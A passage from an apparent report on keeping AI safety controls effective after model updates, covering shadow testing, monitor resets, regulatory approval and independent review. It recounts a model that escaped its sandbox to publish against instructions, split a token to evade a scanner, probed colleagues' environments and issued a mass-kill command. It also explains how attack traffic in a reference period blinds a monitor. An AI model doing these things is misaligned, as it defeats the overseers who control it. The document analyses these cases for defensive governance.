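Once the probe passes the gate, the company runs it in shadow mode, where it scores live prompts but its verdicts have no effect. The current control and any interim measures continue to protect users. For a permission rule, the company logs the commands that the new rule would have blocked.

If the shadow probe performs as expected, it will flag about 10,730 prompts a day, compared with 2,960 for the drifted probe at its threshold of 2.40. The extra 7,770 flagged prompts should include about 181 harmful ones. Reviewers could read a random 1,000 of the extra prompts in about eight hours and should find around 23 harmful ones. The company can also check whether the probe slows the service or fails on unusual input. Shadow mode cannot show how attackers will respond, because the shadow probe doesn't block them.

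The company then enforces the repaired probe's decisions on 1% of accounts, then 10%, 50% and finally all of them. It should assign whole accounts to each group, not individual prompts. Otherwise, an attacker could resend a blocked prompt until it reached the weaker control.

In one week at the 1% stage, the probe would score 70,000 prompts and flag about 750. If its false-positive rate were really 2%, it would flag about 1,450, so the company would notice. But only about 70 of the 70,000 prompts would be harmful, and finding them would require a large audit. The first stages can therefore catch technical faults and excessive blocking, but the evidence for recall has to come mainly from the gate.

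Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, recommend a similar sequence for models that predict the effects of an agent's actions. They propose tests on frozen scenarios, then shadow mode or a limited release, with a definite response to bad results, such as stopping further training, restoring the old version, restricting where the system operates or requiring human review. They warn that there is little direct evidence on automatic approval for systems that keep changing.

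### Recording the baseline and resetting the monitor

The new baseline replaces the old one as the point of comparison, but the company should keep both. For the repaired probe, the record now includes model 8.2, the threshold of 1.91 and the results of the acceptance gate. The team should also record how many repairs it tried and why any failed. It can add the gate's test items to the reference sets, but the next acceptance gate will need new ones, because engineers can now see these.

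The company also needs to reset the drift monitor. The repaired probe flags about the same share of traffic as it did at approval, but harmless prompts still score 0.42 lower than they did on the old model, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that used the old scores as its reference would raise an alarm every day. The company should wait until the repaired probe covers all traffic, collect a new reference period, and then restart any running sums at zero.

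A reset is dangerous if the new reference period contains an attack, because the monitor will treat the attack as normal. This happened in two of Sandoval and Topcu's five series, where each repaired campaign joined the reference traffic at the rate it had reached when the alarm went off. The table shows how all five ended.

| Campaigns repaired, in order | How the series ended | Attack share of the final reference | Labels used |
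| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health, sensitive information, cyber, stereotypes | No alarm for fraud | 54.4% | 2,700 |
| Disinformation, fraud, violence | No alarm for material harm | 42.5% | 1,800 |
| Toxic language, defamation, material harm | Repair failed for violence | 38.3% | 3,300 |
| Material harm, sensitive information | Repair failed for fraud | 31.6% | 3,000 |
| None | Repair failed for stereotypes | 0% | 1,500 |

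Earlier campaigns can strongly affect the outcome of a later one, as the fraud results show. In the main experiment, where each campaign ran alone, all ten fraud episodes ended with an accepted repair. In the series, the repair for fraud passed the gate when fraud came second and failed when it came third. When fraud came fifth, it raised no alarm. The series results come from single runs with different random selections, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

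A monitor becomes less sensitive to new attacks when its reference data already contains attacks. Suppose it tracks the share of verdicts that are uncertain, which is 6% on clean traffic and 30% on attack traffic. With a clean reference, a campaign that grows to 30% of traffic raises the share from 6% to 13.2%, more than double. If attacks already make up 54% of the reference, the share starts at 19%, and the same campaign raises it only to 22.3%.

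If the reference leaves out all attack traffic and the attack continues, the monitor will keep raising alarms about an attack the team already knows about. The company can reset the monitor that looks for new changes but keep a separate limit on missed harm, based on its requirement and not on recent traffic. It should also audit the new reference period before accepting it. If the audit finds far more harmful prompts than usual, the company should treat the attack as unresolved and delay the reset.

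The same risk exists when attacks are rare. The disguised attack raised the number of missed harmful prompts from 260 to 755 a day. If the company accepted 755 as normal, a second attack of the same size would multiply misses by only 1.7, compared with 2.9 for the first. An audit with a limit based on the new baseline would take longer to detect it.

### OpenAI's return of a long-running model

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the long-running model mentioned earlier returned to service. OpenAI had paused internal use of the model after incidents in which it got around the company's controls.

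In one incident, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the competition's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent outside access, and then posted its results publicly.

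In another incident, a scanner detected an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The more persistent model had found a gap that earlier models had not exploited. The scanner had not drifted in the sense of losing an ability.

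OpenAI's older controls checked actions one at a time. The company added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs of evading a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks and gave users a better view of what it was doing.

OpenAI replayed "a small set" of past situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the actions they missed were all low severity. It then restored limited internal access. In the post, written several weeks later, OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards since then.

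The replay tested the safeguards against real failures, but OpenAI did not publish the number of situations, the share of unwanted actions caught, the false-alarm rate or any pass marks. It also did not report an outside check or say whether it had used any of the replayed situations to design the safeguards. A small replay would also leave wide uncertainty. For example, if the monitor had caught all of 20 independent serious actions, its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

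OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the model did not always repeat the unwanted action when it ran again, so a replay without an incident does not prove that the monitor would have caught the original incident. To measure recall, OpenAI would have to count only the replays in which the model misbehaved again, or run the monitor on the original recordings.

The severity ratings also deserve scrutiny, because a rating based only on the outcome would understate how dangerous an action could be in a less protected environment. Two of the missed cases caused little damage. In one, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

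OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them, it says, to interrupt users less often without weakening protection. It publishes no measurements from before and after these adjustments. Each adjustment could lower the monitor's recall, so OpenAI would need to repeat the replay after each one and compare the results with those of the version it first approved.

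## Who must approve a changed control

Someone must still approve a repaired control after it passes its tests. A control that drifts after a model update may never come up for approval, because nobody edited it. Laws and company policies mostly regulate the AI system or the model, and they differ on whether anyone must re-test the surrounding controls after a model update.

Suppose the example company replaces assistant model 8.1 with 8.2 and changes nothing else. The probe's weights and its threshold of 2.326 stay the same, but its recall falls from 74% to 59%, below the 70% minimum. The table shows what four sets of rules would require if they applied to this company.

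| Rules | Does the update need fresh approval? | Who approves | Minimum recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical-device rules | Yes, unless it follows a plan the regulator has already authorised | The regulator, or the manufacturer under the plan | The manufacturer proposes it and the regulator reviews it |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Yes, if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it | Usually the provider itself | None |
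| EU code for general-purpose models | No, but the developer may have to update its safety report | The developer | None |
| NIST's voluntary risk framework | No | Nobody named | None |

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further permission. This is the closest legal equivalent to re-baselining a control under terms agreed in advance.

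The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, and the 2025 edition keeps them. The last column shows what the example company might write if its assistant were a medical device.

| Part | What the FDA asks for | Possible entry for the example company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test | New versions of the same assistant model; a new threshold for the probe |
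| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance | Run the reference sets through the new model, and release it only if the probe passes the acceptance gate |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | A new model may lower recall while false alarms also fall, so the company must test both |

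Under this plan, the company could not release model 8.2 with the old threshold, because the probe would fail the gate. It would have to record the failure. It could then test model 8.2 with a threshold of 1.91, since the plan also covers new thresholds, and release both changes together if the probe passed. Replacing the probe with a different kind of classifier would probably need a new submission because the plan doesn't mention it. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that a planned change needs a new submission if it cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria.

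One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles updating a model while keeping the same probe. A manufacturer has validated software that analyses skin lesions with one camera, and its plan allows phones and tablets whose cameras meet minimum specifications. The manufacturer tests two new phones, finds the software performs as well as before, and needs no new submission. It would need one to use a heat-sensing camera, because the plan does not cover that technology. A new camera changes the images the software receives, much as a new model changes the internal states a probe reads.

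In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to test it against a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in its protocol. The manufacturer needs a new submission even though the FDA had agreed to the retraining. The equivalent for a safety control would be replacing the people or the model labeling the test prompts.

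The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which helps prevent a gradual decline over several updates. In its example of a patient alarm, the manufacturer can retrain the software to reduce false alarms only if sensitivity (recall) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. Loosening that margin after a failed test would change the plan, which generally requires a new submission too.

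The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally makes its device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The updated software had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the manufacturer had to check that the update did not perform worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

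*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 (17%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 included a plan. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, a limit that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes as a common problem for innovative AI devices.

That limit matters for safety controls because nobody can predict the next disguise attackers will use. A company can still plan its response, for example by committing to refit the probe when an audit finds a new kind of attack, with a minimum number of labelled examples for training and others for testing. The FDA similarly lets a manufacturer name drift in the data as a trigger for retraining. It also suggests that manufacturers consider how they will detect worse performance in subgroups of patients and when they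 will roll back an update.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including some in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A general assistant would not normally be high-risk, but suppose the example company sells its assistant to employers to screen job applicants.

The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that such a change requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider can avoid a new assessment by defining future changes during the first one and describing them in the system's technical documentation. The Act does not specify how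 detailed that description must be.

If the company had described future model updates and the tests they must pass, model 8.2 would need no new assessment as long as it stayed within that description. Failing a probe test would probably put it outside the description. If the company had not described any updates, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the loss of recall affected compliance. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no minimum recall for a classifier, so the company and a regulator could disagree about whether 59% recall was enough.

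For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself. The company might therefore have to repeat the assessment and document the result without needing independent approval.

The Act also requires post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. This monitoring could reveal the probe's lower recall even if the company had wrongly decided that the update was minor. But the requirement doesn't specify how often to test a control or how large a loss should trigger a repair.

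These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A strict approval rule can make drift worse. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that manufacturers of medical AI often sell static models in the EU because new assessments are costly, although a static model gradually becomes less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. The reform would add predetermined change control plans to EU device law. A company that needed months of paperwork for each new threshold might likewise leave a drifted probe unchanged.

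### General-purpose models and OpenAI's framework

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, describes how the company applies the Code's rules on updating a model's safety report.

OpenAI commits to update the report if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the model's systemic risks "has been materially undermined". Reasons could include a serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe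 or safer under the Code.

Suppose the example company followed the same policy. Model 8.2 contains a security fix and may be no more capable than model 8.1, so the six-month review might not lead to an updated report. The main commitment could still apply, because a probe that misses many more harmful prompts weakens the case that the risks are acceptable. But the company would know that the probe was missing more prompts only if it had re-tested it.

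OpenAI's framework makes the most relevant re-test optional. It says OpenAI "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations", and it lists the release of an updated model as a possible trigger. These evaluations help OpenAI decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. A company could therefore skip the test, miss the drift, and see no reason to update its report.

Other parts of the framework reduce this risk. OpenAI says its risk assessments examine whether safeguards work, and that it monitors models after release with classifiers and human review. It also records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. A company could list "a new model version without a fresh test of every probe" among these conditions, which would make the re-test much harder to skip. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may also go beyond what the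 law requires.

The framework covers only severe harm, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A probe that stopped detecting requests for help with biological weapons would clearly matter under this definition, but one that missed ordinary fraud probably would not.

OpenAI's written justification resembles a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This format could help with control drift because each claim needs evidence. If the case for model 8.1 relies on a probe with 74% recall, the company cannot reuse that figure for model 8.2 without a new measurement. The safety case prevents such reuse only if someone checks which claims the update affects.

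### Monitoring standards without a pass mark

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and its item on production monitoring, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, does not specify who must approve a changed control. The item's main instruction is to monitor the "functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components". A probe is a component, so the company should notice that the probe's recall has fallen. The item also suggests control limits, alerts and clear responsibilities for human overseers, but it sets no minimum performance.

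The Secure Controls Framework's entry on agent baselines requires even less. A company could satisfy it without testing the probe that guards an agent, because the agent could behave as before while the probe fails.

In NIST's 2026 report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues list as open questions who should monitor a deployed system, how often, and how to balance automated monitoring with human checks. The report does not set a pass mark or name an approver for each control, and was not meant to, so a company that wants these has to choose them itself.

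### The operating team or an independent reviewer

Companies already have bodies that review their most dangerous models. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) describes escalation to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, approval by internal councils at Google DeepMind, and review by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reports to company leaders and a board committee. These bodies are separate from the engineers who run a classifier, but they belong to the company or its governance structure. They deal mainly with major decisions about models, so they might never review a new threshold for one probe.

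Developers have considered outside oversight for some time. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it examined expressed an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. That intention does not give outsiders the power to stop a release. OpenAI's 2026 framework is also noncommittal, saying that the company "may" ask external experts whether its safeguards are sufficient.

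If the operating team approves its own repairs, it can act quickly and draw on its knowledge of the system, such as which prompt template the model uses, which inputs bypass the probe and which software changed last week. An outsider without this knowledge might approve a test that never uses the file-upload feature. But the team wants its work to succeed and may be under pressure to finish, so it can choose a favourable test set or excuse a narrow failure.

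The available cases support parts of both arguments. Apollo Research's attacks on Claude Code's auto mode show that outside testers can find weaknesses a developer has missed. But Anthropic also had an outside partner for its cybersecurity evaluations, and the open internet connection still went unnoticed for months. An outside organisation helps only if someone has a clear duty to check each control. None of these cases compares team approval with independent approval, so they cannot show which leads to fewer bad decisions.

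Whether an independent review is worth the delay depends on how often it catches a bad repair. If model 8.2 is already in service with the drifted probe, the company misses 412 harmful prompts a day instead of 260, so waiting five days for a reviewer lets through about 760 more. Suppose the repair has a true recall of only 64%, although the team's test suggested 74%. Over the 90 days until the next full test, it would let through about 9,000 more harmful prompts than a repair that achieved 74%. By this rough calculation, the review prevents more harm than it causes if it catches such an error in at least one repair out of twelve, ignoring the time needed to make a better repair.

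The delay does less harm if the company keeps model 8.1 in service during the review. No additional harmful prompts get through, though users have to wait for the security fix. The company can also use interim measures, such as a lower threshold.

Following the model of the FDA's system, an independent reviewer could approve the pass marks, permitted repairs and test method in advance, and the operating team could then make each repair. For a safety control, the reviewer should also keep the test items and report only whether the repair passed. The reviewer could come from another department, provided they do not report to the manager responsible for the release and have the authority to block it. For controls against the most severe harms, an outside evaluator would be better because even a separate department shares the company's commercial interests.

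The company can also set different rules for tightening and loosening a control. The team could lower a threshold or roll back a model immediately, followed by an independent review within a few days to check for excessive blocking. The team would need approval before making any change that might let more harm through, including a higher threshold, a new exception or a model update that nobody has tested with the existing probes. Under this rule, the engineer who raised the probe's threshold from 2.326 to 2.40 to reduce false alarms would have needed a second signature.
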